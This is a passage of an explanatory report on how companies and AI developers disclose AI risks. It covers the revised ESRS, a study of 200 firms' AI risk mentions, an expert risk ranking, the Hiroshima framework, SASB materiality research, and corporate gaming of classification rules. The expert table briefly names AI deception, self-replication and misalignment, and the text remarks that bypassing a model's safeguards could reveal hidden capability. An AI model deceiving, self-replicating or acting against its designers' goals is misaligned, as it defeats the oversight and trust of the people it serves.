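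The Commission finalised the revised ESRS on 3 July 2026, after a public consultation from 6 May to 3 June. The directive had told it to remove the least important datapoints, prefer numbers to narrative text where possible, separate mandatory from voluntary items more clearly and give better instructions on materiality. The EU was also worried that auditors might unintentionally push companies into reporting unnecessary information or spending too much on the assessment. The accounting firm BDO's summary, *EC adopts delegated acts on revised ESRSs*, notes a clarification that companies need not meet the specific needs of each individual user.

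The preference for numbers could make reports easier to compare. The other changes make them shorter, and the revised standards forbid most immaterial disclosures. A company that is unsure about a new risk such as AI therefore has both a legal and a commercial argument for leaving it out.

### What 200 large companies say about AI

Most companies do not yet have to report on AI risks in a standard form, so what they publish shows fairly well what they choose to mention. Saeri and colleagues examined this for 200 companies, comprising the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

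The researchers searched the companies' websites in early 2026 and collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, sustainability reports and statements of AI principles. A search of the text for 165 terms related to AI and its risks found 7,085 passages. A language model sorted the passages by 24 types of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 74 earlier lists. A person then reviewed the evidence and decided whether a company had acknowledged a risk. In a check on 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders at least as well as the coders agreed with one another. The researchers also managed to email 173 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

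The standard for an acknowledgement was low. A company had to recognise that a risk exists or is relevant, but did not have to describe a response. In one passage, for example, Intel explains that generative models can perpetuate social biases and be used to write phishing emails. This counts as acknowledging discrimination and fraud, although Intel is describing such models in general and does not say that it faces either problem itself.

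Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%), counting each randomly drawn company as nine. The 100 largest companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 of 24 risks, compared with about 1.1 for the largest 1,000.

Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Among the 100 largest companies, 41% mentioned discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, 29% fraud and scams, 26% loss of privacy, and 25% the devaluation of human creativity, which includes the copying of creative work. Only 4% of companies mentioned the risk in the hospital example, a model that works less well for some groups, and 15% mentioned the retailer's risk, weaknesses in an AI system that attackers can exploit.

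Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described measures against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any particular risk. They rarely said which risk each measure addressed. A reader might learn that a bank has an AI ethics committee and regular reviews without learning which AI risks it faces.

A company may manage a risk well but not disclose it, perhaps because admitting to it would attract criticism while competitors stay quiet. But as Saeri and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that does nothing about the risk.

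### The experts' ranking

The researchers needed a ranking of risks to judge whether companies mention the right ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

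Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each risk, they considered the next five years and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The main scenario assumed that governments and organisations would take no additional measures against AI risks.

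The table sets the five risks with the highest average severity beside what the 100 largest companies acknowledged:

| Risk | Experts' probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or self-replication) | 21.5% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 16.6% | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
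| Power centralization | 18.0% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

Across the 23 risks they could compare, Saeri and colleagues found no clear correlation between how severe a risk was and how often companies mentioned it. The rank correlation was −0.16, where 1 would mean that companies mentioned the most severe risks most often and −1 that they mentioned them least often. With so few risks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28. A weak positive link or a moderate negative one is therefore possible, but it is unlikely that companies mainly mention the most severe risks.

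The one severe risk that many companies acknowledged, weapons and cyberattacks, may be less of an exception than it seems. The category covers both biological weapons and malware written with AI, so a bank that warns its shareholders about better malware counts as having acknowledged all of it.

The experts' numbers are also uncertain. The average severity scores of the top five differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their exact order means little. Experts who agree to a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and 79% of the respondents lived in Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The ranking would still hold if the experts overestimated every risk by a similar amount, but not if they overestimated only the unfamiliar ones.

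Using severity as a test of materiality has a more basic problem. The experts rated harm to the whole world, whereas a company reports on its own risks and impacts. Competition between AI developers may be extremely dangerous, but a soft drinks company has little to report about it and could reasonably judge it immaterial.

### Exposed companies and responsible companies

A fairer comparison uses the risks that concern each company. The experts had also rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk and how responsible different kinds of organisation were for addressing it.

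Companies were modestly more likely to acknowledge a risk if their sector was more vulnerable to it. Among the 100 largest companies, the probability of acknowledgement was 7.4 percentage points higher for each additional point on the five-point vulnerability scale. For discrimination, 59% of companies in extremely vulnerable sectors acknowledged the risk, compared with 31% in moderately vulnerable ones. When experts judged a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, its companies still failed to acknowledge that risk 77% of the time.

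Some of this link may reflect how much technology companies write about AI. The experts considered the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, among the most vulnerable to most risks. Information companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks, compared with 0.6 for companies in mining, construction and most kinds of manufacturing.

Saeri and colleagues found no apparent link between which AI risks companies acknowledge and how much responsibility experts assign them for those risks. Experts consider the developers of general-purpose models highly responsible for most AI risks. Of the 13 such developers among the 100 largest companies, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against the goals or values of their designers or users.

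The survey defined vulnerability partly as how much an organisation would be harmed, which is close to financial materiality, and responsibility partly as how far the organisation causes the harm, which is closer to impact materiality. So the companies behaved roughly as if they were applying a weak financial test and no impact test. Saeri and colleagues likewise argue that companies left to choose will report risks to their own finances and neglect those borne by the public. The companies may have behaved this way partly because about two-fifths of the documents were annual reports, which companies write mainly for investors.

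The pattern supports giving companies some prescribed topics, as Saeri and colleagues recommend. It is weaker evidence about formal self-assessment, because the researchers counted what companies published and did not test whether a company that carefully followed GRI or the ESRS would report more of the important risks.

### Who and what the study missed

The study covered only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This gap matters most for the findings about developers, since those three firms make some of the leading models. The study included only 13 developers, so if one more of them had acknowledged misalignment, the share doing so would have risen from 15% to 23%.

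The researchers also excluded model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models, because they were studying how companies treat risk overall. But a developer is quite likely to discuss misalignment in a model card, next to its test results. So the 15% figure shows that developers seldom raise misalignment in corporate documents, where an investor would look, but it may understate how much they tell technical readers.

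Keyword searches also miss things. The documents date from early 2026 or before, so a company that has since published its first AI policy would still count as silent.

American annual reports provide further evidence of the same behaviour. Listed companies in the United States must describe their main risks each year in a filing called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines how these filings cover AI. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary of the results, a growing number of companies mention AI risks, but they write mostly about legal problems and competition. Investors are the intended readers, so this focus is to be expected.

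For a sample of 50 companies, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also sorted risks to society by the MIT list. They counted ten companies under unequal performance across groups and three under unfair discrimination. Among the 100 largest companies, Saeri and colleagues counted four under unequal performance and 41 under unfair discrimination. Differences in the companies and documents studied may explain some of the gap. Some of it probably also comes from how the researchers classified vague warnings, because companies choose their own words and a warning about biased algorithms could fit either heading.

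In December 2025, the Investor Advisory Committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission made a similar complaint. The committee, which represents investors' interests, described companies' disclosures about AI as "uneven and inconsistent".

### The first Hiroshima reports

Asking every company the same questions may not solve the problem. In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for organisations that develop or use advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process that the G7 began in 2023. The first version had 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers.

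By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read all 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 survey responses.

The organisations answered the same questions but covered different things. Thirteen described policies for the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest took other approaches. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

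The answers were mostly general and hard to verify. Many questions were about whether an organisation did something, so it was easy to say yes without explaining how. Organisations described attempts to find dangerous flaws in their systems but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. Some well-resourced developers under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail in their answers than smaller firms did, and referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere.

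Freedom to choose did allow a start-up, a telecommunications company and a large developer to use the same framework, and some participants found that writing the report helped them clarify responsibilities and notice gaps in their procedures. Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some open questions but adding minimum expectations, more figures and separate guidance for organisations of different roles and sizes. They also want them to say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked.

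They warn that companies may resist changes that make reports easier to compare, because comparison could expose their weaknesses. The participants were probably among the most willing to be open, yet fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped develop the framework submitted a report.

A second version followed in May 2026, with more structured questions and separate ones for developers, application providers and deployers. According to Saeri and colleagues, it still has no questions about which AI risks an organisation is exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk.

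## Comparability and the evidence for industry-specific topics

The Hiroshima reports showed that companies can answer the same questions and still produce reports that are hard to compare. Industry-specific standards should make comparison easier, but whether they do depends on which comparison a reader wants to make. A patient might want to compare two hospitals that diagnose skin cancer with AI. An insurer that covers both the hospital and the retailer might want to know which faces the greater risk. The hospital's board might want to know whether its model is safer than it was last year.

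### Within an industry, across industries and over time

A tailored list helps most with comparisons within an industry. If every hospital has to report its model's accuracy for the skin tone on which it performs worst, and measures it in the same way, patients can compare two hospitals. A uniform standard could require the same figure, but it would have to require it from retailers and banks too. In practice, it would probably require something more general, such as average accuracy.

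Industry-specific lists make comparisons across industries harder. If hospitals report accuracy by skin tone and retailers report losses from doctored photographs, the insurer has no common figure to compare. This sometimes matters less than it seems, because a common figure can mislead. The hospital and the retailer in the earlier example had the same fault rate but caused very different harm. Other facts, such as how much electricity a model uses or whether an outsider has tested it, mean much the same in every industry. If separate lists word these items differently, they can make them harder to compare for no good reason.

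Comparisons over time depend on how often the list changes. Suppose hospitals report average accuracy until 2027 and accuracy for the worst-served group from 2028. The published figure might fall from 96% to 91% even though the model is the same. Readers would notice that the model hadn't changed only if hospitals reported both figures for at least one year. Uniform standards have this problem too, but an organisation that maintains 77 lists has more revisions to make, and the breaks come in different years for different industries. AI standards would probably need frequent revision under either design, since a test that every new model passes can no longer be used to tell which is safer.

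All three comparisons are harder when a company operates in several industries. Suppose the hospital group also owns pharmacies and a health insurer, and consults the topics for each business. Readers can compare its insurance arm with other insurers only if the group publishes separate figures for it. A single total, such as complaints about automated decisions, would mix wrong diagnoses with refused claims, and no other company's total would have the same mixture. If the group then sold its pharmacies, the total would improve without any part of the business becoming safer. A uniform standard makes such totals easier to produce, but they don't show which business the complaints come from. The developer of a general-purpose model has an extreme version of this problem.

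### A test with share prices

A tailored list helps readers only if it contains the right topics. Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Corporate Sustainability*, used share prices to test SASB's choice of topics. They reasoned that if SASB had identified the financially material ones, companies that improved on them should later earn higher returns, while improvements on other topics should make little difference. They were not certain that SASB had done so, because lobbying by companies or campaigners could have put the wrong topics on the lists.

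Their scores came from KLD, a database that has rated American companies since 1991. It marks each strength or concern as present (1) or absent (0) for each company. Two researchers separately matched its 124 items to SASB's lists for 45 industries, and disagreed about only 2% of the matches. The sample had 2,396 companies and 14,388 yearly observations.

Khan and colleagues gave each company two scores, one for the topics SASB considered material to its industry and one for all other topics, by subtracting its concerns from its strengths. They took the change in each score since the previous year and removed the part explained by the company's sector or by changes in its size, profitability, debt and similar features. Each spring, they put the fifth of companies with the largest unexplained improvement into one hypothetical portfolio and the fifth with the smallest into another, and followed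 both for a year. They then calculated each portfolio's "alpha", the return left over after accounting for overall market movements and four other factors known to affect returns.

On material topics, the top portfolio beat the bottom one by 2.7% to 7.5% a year, depending on how the researchers built the portfolios. On immaterial topics, the top portfolio had a significant advantage in only one of four versions. A portfolio of companies that did well on material topics and badly on immaterial ones had an alpha of 4.8% a year, compared with −0.4% for a portfolio of companies with the opposite pattern, though each held only about 35 stocks. Profit margins also grew faster among companies that had improved on material topics.

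Some details in the study are reasons for caution about its result. When Khan and colleagues used the full range of scores instead of just separating out the top fifth, the link was weak or statistically insignificant. Companies in the middle fifth even had lower returns than those in the bottom fifth, which is odd if steady progress on SASB's topics raises returns. The researchers also applied lists from 2013 and 2014 to returns going back to the early 1990s. SASB had chosen its topics partly on evidence of financial impact, so some of the events behind its choices may also have affected the returns in the test. Serafeim had served on SASB's Standards Council, as the paper discloses.

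The study was nonetheless very influential. In 2021, SASB's chief executive cited it to the American securities regulator as independent validation of SASB's process.

### What survived re-analysis

Luca Berchicci and Andrew King checked the result in *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality* (2022) by repeating the calculation under many reasonable modelling choices to see whether the answer depended on them. They reproduced the original estimate but concluded that it was a statistical artifact.

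King explains the main problem in *ESG and Alpha*, a magazine article he co-wrote for Institutional Investor. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) In any given year, about 75% of the companies had no change in their material score. The rest had risen or fallen, so it was hard to fill a top fifth with companies that had really improved. The statistical adjustment separated the tied companies by comparing each one's actual change with its predicted change. If the model predicted a fall of 0.2 points and the score stayed the same, the company counted as having improved by 0.2. King reports that companies in the dirtiest industries therefore tended to look more sustainable. When he and Berchicci corrected this, the link with returns disappeared. They also tried other models and machine learning, and found no reliable way to predict returns from the scores.

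Khan and colleagues had seen the ties as a practical difficulty. They wrote that the adjustment let them put exactly a fifth of companies in each portfolio. They got similar results with a simpler adjustment that subtracted the sector's average change, but it also separates companies whose own scores have not changed, so it does not answer the objection.

A later paper, *Material ESG Alpha* (Ahn, Patatoukas and Skiadopoulos, 2023), also reproduced the original advantage, at 0.22% a month, but found that it was indistinguishable from zero after allowing for profitability and growth. Large, profitable, slow-growing companies were more likely to improve their material scores in the following year, perhaps because they had money to spare for such work, and profitable companies that invest cautiously tend to earn higher returns anyway. A portfolio picked only by size, profitability and growth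 had about the same returns and the same overall ESG score. Commercial share indices based on SASB's topics did no better than ordinary ones.

These re-analyses undermine the claim that investors could beat the market by following SASB's lists, but they do not show that SASB chose the wrong topics. Ahn and colleagues point out that information can matter to a reasonable investor even if it does not produce an unusual return. For example, a well-known danger may already be reflected in the share price and still be material. The scores are also a crude way to detect a company's progress, since they stay the same for three companies in four.

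One of the original findings does not depend on the disputed returns. Khan and colleagues compared KLD's overall score, which counts every item equally, with the scores for material and immaterial topics. In every sector, the overall score correlated at about 0.8 with the immaterial score but only about 0.4 with the material one. So if SASB's lists are roughly right, an equally weighted total mostly reflects topics that matter little to investors in that industry.

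None of these tests says much about impact materiality, because share prices do not reflect harm that nobody notices.

### What companies did with the lists

*A double-edged sword* (Göttsche, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies changed their behaviour after SASB published its lists. SASB released them sector by sector between July 2013 and March 2016, so the researchers could compare American companies that already had a list with those that did not yet have one. They measured performance with scores from RepRisk, which tracks reports of environmental and social incidents and rates companies from 0 (best) to 100.

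RepRisk's total score divides into a material and an immaterial part. American Airlines, for example, had a score of 41.5 at the end of its 2018 financial year. Incidents on topics that SASB lists for airlines, such as labour practices and greenhouse gases, accounted for 29.7 points. The other 11.8 came from topics not on the airline list, such as customer privacy.

After the lists appeared, the material score fell by an average of 1.92 points (9.2%) and the immaterial score rose by 1.92 points (16.8%), so the total hardly changed. The exact match is partly luck, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, but the opposite changes suggest that companies moved their efforts from one set of topics to the other. The changes began 10 to 12 months after a list came out. Göttsche and colleagues found a similar shift in companies' internal policies. Because RepRisk depends heavily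 on media coverage, they also checked carbon emissions and fines for unsafe workplaces, and the results supported the main finding.

The effect was larger in sectors where managers and investors had disagreed about what was material. In SASB's working group on health care delivery, for example, all the investors but only half of the company representatives voted to include transparent pricing and billing. The larger effect suggests that managers learned something from the lists about what investors wanted. It doesn't show that the investors were right, and people who cared about the neglected topics were worse off.

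A list of AI topics could have the same effect. If the hospital standard included accuracy by skin tone but not data privacy, a hospital might pay for better training images by cutting the budget for protecting patients' photographs. Omitting privacy from the standard would then leave the photographs less protected, as well as leaving a gap in the report.

### Why ratings disagree

Even a good list of topics does not make companies' figures comparable. The best evidence comes from sustainability ratings, because several agencies often rate the same company and reach different results. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014 from six agencies, including MSCI, S&P Global and Moody's. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

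Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope is what an agency covers, so two ratings may differ because only one considers lobbying. Measurement is how an agency judges a topic. One agency might assess labour practices by how many workers leave, and another by how many sue. Weight is how much each topic counts towards the final rating.

To separate these effects, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. Their estimates explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the actual ratings. For each pair of agencies, they attributed a difference to scope if it came from categories that only one of the two covered. They then applied identical weights to the shared categories, so that any difference there had to come from measurement. They attributed the remaining difference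 to weight.

| Source of disagreement | Average for all 15 pairs | Average for the 10 pairs without MSCI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | 67% |
| Scope | 38% | 23% |
| Weight | 6% | 10% |

Including MSCI raises the share of the disagreement due to scope, because MSCI covers fewer categories than most of the other agencies. Without MSCI, measurement accounts for about two-thirds of the disagreement.

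An agreed list of topics would address differences in scope but leave most of the disagreement, since the agencies would still measure the same topics differently. Berg and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated their analysis with SASB's categories instead of their own, so the importance of measurement did not result from how they had sorted the indicators.

Part of the measurement problem is a halo effect. A company that scores well in one of a rating agency's categories tends to score well in that agency's other categories. This accounts for 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Something similar could happen in AI if the same experts grade a model's answers on several risks and already have an opinion of its developer.

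These findings concern outside raters, who can choose their own indicators, so they probably overstate the problem for companies that follow a standard. SASB prescribes metrics as well as topics, so two hospitals that used its metrics would avoid some of this disagreement. But IFRS S1 lets companies replace those metrics, and the disagreement would return if they did.

Rating agencies still disagree. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Indian conglomerate Adani. In 2023, Sustainalytics raised concerns about Adani's governance, while MSCI kept an A rating for one of its companies, Adani Green Energy. It is hard to tell whether the agencies contradicted each other, because Sustainalytics was judging governance and MSCI was rating a single company in the group.

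Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose having regulators standardise the ratings, because that would make an imperfect measure permanent and give companies a fixed target to manipulate. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon see a benefit in harmonising what companies disclose. The two positions are compatible, since raters could start from the same facts and still judge them differently.

### One metric for every industry

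In 2013, the UK began to require listed companies in all industries to report a common metric, their greenhouse gas emissions, in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues (2021) found that the affected companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Göttsche and colleagues cite the study in arguing that disclosure can change companies' behaviour by making information easier to find, even if that information was already public.

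This is good evidence that a rule can be useful without being tailored. But Downar and colleagues compared one common metric with no such requirement, so their results don't show that uniform rules work better than tailored ones. Nobody knows whether a separate metric for each industry would have reduced emissions more.

Emissions are also unusually easy to standardise. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a mine or a bank. Few AI risks can be measured in a common unit like this, because the harm from an error usually depends on where the system is used.

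### What two developers must disclose

Some AI risks depend much less on the industry, and a common measure may suit them better. For example, a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers often test for this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and publish the results in a report on the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what such reports should contain, developed with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

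STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how the developer built and graded the test, how it got the model to answer, how the model performed, how people or another baseline performed, and what the developer concluded. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one it partly satisfies. Not all the criteria apply to every test, because some are about human graders and others about automated ones.

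The following invented results show why a reader needs these details. Both developers use a benchmark of 48 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, where a higher score is more worrying.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 52% | 64% |
| Questions used | all 48 | the 20 hardest |
| Form of answer | written | multiple choice |
| Safeguards during the test | on | off |
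| Attempts at each question | one | best of ten |
| Human comparison | experts: 45% | undergraduates: 60% |

These scores are not enough to tell which model is more dangerous. A's model looks safer, but A tested it with safeguards on, so it may have refused questions it could have answered correctly. If someone bypassed the safeguards, it might prove more capable than B's. B made its test easier by offering a choice of answers and counting the best of ten attempts, but harder by using only the most difficult questions.

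The human comparisons don't help much either, because A's model beat experts while B's beat undergraduates. STREAM calls for developers to describe the people in the comparison and how they took the test. It also calls for them to report which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Otherwise, two developers could get the same score and draw opposite conclusions.

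Two scores can also differ by chance. If both developers had used all 48 questions under the same conditions and marked each answer right or wrong, each score would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 12 points could easily be luck. STREAM therefore requires reports to state the number of questions and runs, and to give a measure of uncertainty.

Readers also need the same details to compare results over time. For example, when OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed the published benchmark ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may have been an improvement, but a reader who compared o3's score with an older model's multiple-choice score could wrongly conclude that o3 was less capable, when its score was lower because the test was harder.

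STREAM also requires all this information to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule avoids a weakness of the first Hiroshima reports, in which some large developers referred readers to other documents. Developers may keep dangerous details private if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The public then has to trust the body's judgement on those points.

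McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades reporting and should not be used to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test or a dangerous model. Two developers could also get full marks while using different benchmarks. Readers could tell from their reports that the results are not comparable, but only an evaluation standard that required common safety benchmarks and test conditions could make them comparable.

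### When the safer model depends on the sector

Suppose that two developers have tested their models in exactly the same way. A buyer may still want to know which is safer overall, and the answer can depend on the sector. In this invented example, each model has a score out of 100 on three tests, and higher is safer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the worst-served skin tone | 92 | 80 |
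| Resistance to doctored images | 60 | 84 |
| Protection of personal data | 82 | 82 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **78.0** | **82.0** |
| **Total with hospital weights (70%, 10%, 20%)** | **86.8** | **80.8** |
| **Total with retail weights (10%, 70%, 20%)** | **67.6** | **83.2** |

With equal weights, B is safer. A hospital gives much more weight to accuracy across skin tones, which makes A safer for it. A retailer should still choose B. The data protection scores are the same, so they don't affect the order. A leads by 12 points on skin tone and trails by 24 on doctored images, so it ranks as safer whenever skin tone has more than twice the weight of doctored images.

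Berg and colleagues found that weights cause only 6% of the disagreement between ratings, but that figure is an average over hundreds of companies and dozens of categories, where many differences cancel out. Weights matter more when two models are compared on only a few tests and each is good at what the other does badly.

Measurement can still change the result. If A's developer had tested it on unusually clear photographs and its real score for skin tone were 83, its hospital total would fall to 80.5 and B would be slightly safer there too. A hospital that chose its weights carefully but never asked about the photographs would then buy the wrong model.

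A's 86.8 for hospitals and B's 83.2 for retailers do not show that the hospital has the safer system, because the two totals weight the risks differently. A bank could apply its own weights if the developers published all three test scores, but it could not recover those scores from a single total.

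## How companies and developers game uniform and tailored rules

Separate test scores would let a bank apply its own weights, but they will help it choose the safer model only if they reflect how the models behave outside the test. A developer can raise a score without making its model safer, and a deployer can pick a list of topics that leaves out its worst risk. Both are gaming, even if no one lies, because the report looks better while the risk stays the same.

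Suppose three hospitals leave the skin cancer model's accuracy by skin tone out of their reports. The first tested it, found almost no difference and made a legitimate judgement that readers had more important things to learn. The second misread the standard and thought the topic applied only to developers. The third found a large difference and left it out for that reason. Only the third is gaming the standard, but readers can't tell that from the reports.

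Vague rules make errors and disagreements likely. The EU's AI Act makes companies classify their own systems by risk, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the European Commission has never presented a specific method for calculating that risk. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) offers practitioners a questionnaire that asks whether the Act covers their system, whether the system's use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and whether it profiles people. A guide like this can prevent honest errors, but a company that wants a particular result can still slant its answers.

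Motives are easier to infer from many companies than from one. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of a threshold, so if companies cluster just on the favourable side, some probably aimed to land there.

### Choosing the industry

The best evidence that companies game classification rules comes from how they divide their sales between industries. American securities rules classify a company with several businesses under the industry that brings in the most sales. *Industry Window Dressing* (Chen, Cohen and Lou, 2016) looked at companies whose two largest businesses were in one industry that investors currently favoured and one that they did not. The number of companies jumped by 29% just past the point where the favoured business's sales overtook the other's, and nowhere else. If managers ignored the rule, the number should change smoothly around that point.

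Rock of Ages, for example, mined stone and made gravestones, but counted as a retailer because most of its revenue came from retail sales. In 2008, when mining was in favour, it shifted some of its sales to its mining business and ended the year with 50.7% of sales from mining, so it counted as a mining company.

Companies just over the threshold had unusually low profit margins in the favoured business, which suggests that they cut prices to sell more. Later corrections to company accounts suggest that some had also misreported their sales. Companies had an incentive to switch to a favoured industry, because their shares gained an average of 1.4% more than expected when they first announced the move.

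These managers wanted a higher share price. Nobody seems to have tested whether companies choose a SASB industry to avoid reporting on an awkward topic, though this would take much less effort because a company would not have to move any sales. The IFRS Foundation's *Understanding the SASB Standards* leaves each company to decide which standards, topics and metrics apply to it.

### A retailer with two lists

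The ISSB's *[Draft] IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2022) shows how much the choice can matter. It set out the climate-related parts of the SASB Standards for online retailers and, separately, for general retailers such as department stores:

| Information requested | Online retail | General retail |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | yes | yes |
| Water use | yes | no |
| Environmental planning for data centres | yes | no |
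| Emissions from deliveries | yes | no |
| Efforts to make deliveries less harmful | yes | no |

A hypothetical retailer sells through both shops and a website. One year it closes some shops and delivers more goods to people's homes. Its energy use falls from 500,000 to 400,000 gigajoules, which saves about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but emissions from deliveries rise from 30,000 to 55,000 tonnes, so its total emissions rise by about 15,000 tonnes. Its report will show only the 20% cut in energy use if it follows the general retail list, but will also show the 83% rise in delivery emissions if it follows the online list.

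The draft was meant to restrict companies' choice. It limited the online industry to companies that sell only online, and stated that general retailers with a website "should also consider" the online topics. But a retailer could consider delivery emissions and conclude that they do not matter to investors. Choosing the general list also has a drawback, because the full standard covers data security and average hourly pay, as Walmart's index of its SASB disclosures shows. A retailer with low wages and a large delivery fleet might prefer to take a few topics from each list.

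Companies can also use several industry standards to tell readers more. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Reporting Framework Summary* refers to five, including both retail standards, and shows where to find the company's delivery emissions.

### Disclaiming a sensitive use

An AI developer can use its terms of service to avoid sector-specific reporting. Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose chatbot and its terms forbid customers to use it for medical advice. The developer then treats the chatbot as office software and reports only on outages and data breaches. If thousands of people still ask the chatbot about their symptoms every day, the medical risk is unchanged, but the developer doesn't report it.

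Such a ban can be legitimate. A developer that has not tested its model on medical questions ought to warn people, and it may also reduce exposure by training the model to refuse such questions or closing the accounts of clinics that break the rule. The ban looks more like gaming if the developer knows that customers ignore it, does nothing to stop them and profits from their use.

The EU AI Act gives companies some reason to forbid high-risk uses in their terms, because a system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, defines that purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider therefore cannot safely advertise a chatbot to clinics while forbidding medical use in the small print. A hospital that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose against the provider's instructions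 can take on the provider's duties, although it knows far less about how the developer trained the model. Nobody appears to have counted how often developers use disclaimers to avoid testing or reporting.

### Calling a risk immaterial

A company that accepts its industry's list can still drop topics from it, sometimes for good reason. The IFRS Foundation's guide gives the example of genetically modified organisms, a topic for the chemicals industry that may be irrelevant to a company with no agricultural business. SiteOne, an American distributor of landscaping supplies, says in its *2024 SASB Disclosure Matrix* (2024) that it left out certain information partly because it does not consider that information material. That may be right, but a reader would need the missing information to check.

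This is also why there is so little evidence on the abuse of materiality judgements. Researchers can count the topics that companies leave out, as Saeri and colleagues did for AI risks, but can rarely tell what the companies knew.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act makes a similar judgement the basis for a legal exemption. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Systems for these uses normally count as high-risk and must meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 6(3), a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for a person's assessment. The provider decides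 whether its own system qualifies, except that a system that profiles people is never exempt.

The skin cancer model would probably not qualify, because the exemption covers only Annex III, and in the EU the model would be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Suppose instead that a company sells software that turns emergency patients' descriptions of their symptoms into short notes for the nurse who decides whom to treat first. The company could reasonably say that the software only prepares for the nurse's assessment. But if the nurses are too busy to read anything except the notes, leaving chest pain out of a note may determine how long a patient waits. Claiming the exemption is gaming if the company knows this, but it may simply be a mistake if the company never asked how nurses use the notes.

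Authorities can make a provider correct a wrong classification, but they can fine it for the misclassification only if they show that it was trying to avoid the requirements.

The EU's amendment of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the exemption. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register exempted systems in an EU database. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that the European Parliament and the member states' governments restored the duty but simplified what providers must enter. Providers must still document their reasoning before they put the system on the market. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) lists the simpler registration among the amendment's "lighter administrative asks".

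It is too early to say how providers will use the exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Clear guidelines could reduce honest errors and make unjustified claims to the exemption easier to recognise.

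### Lobbying over the list

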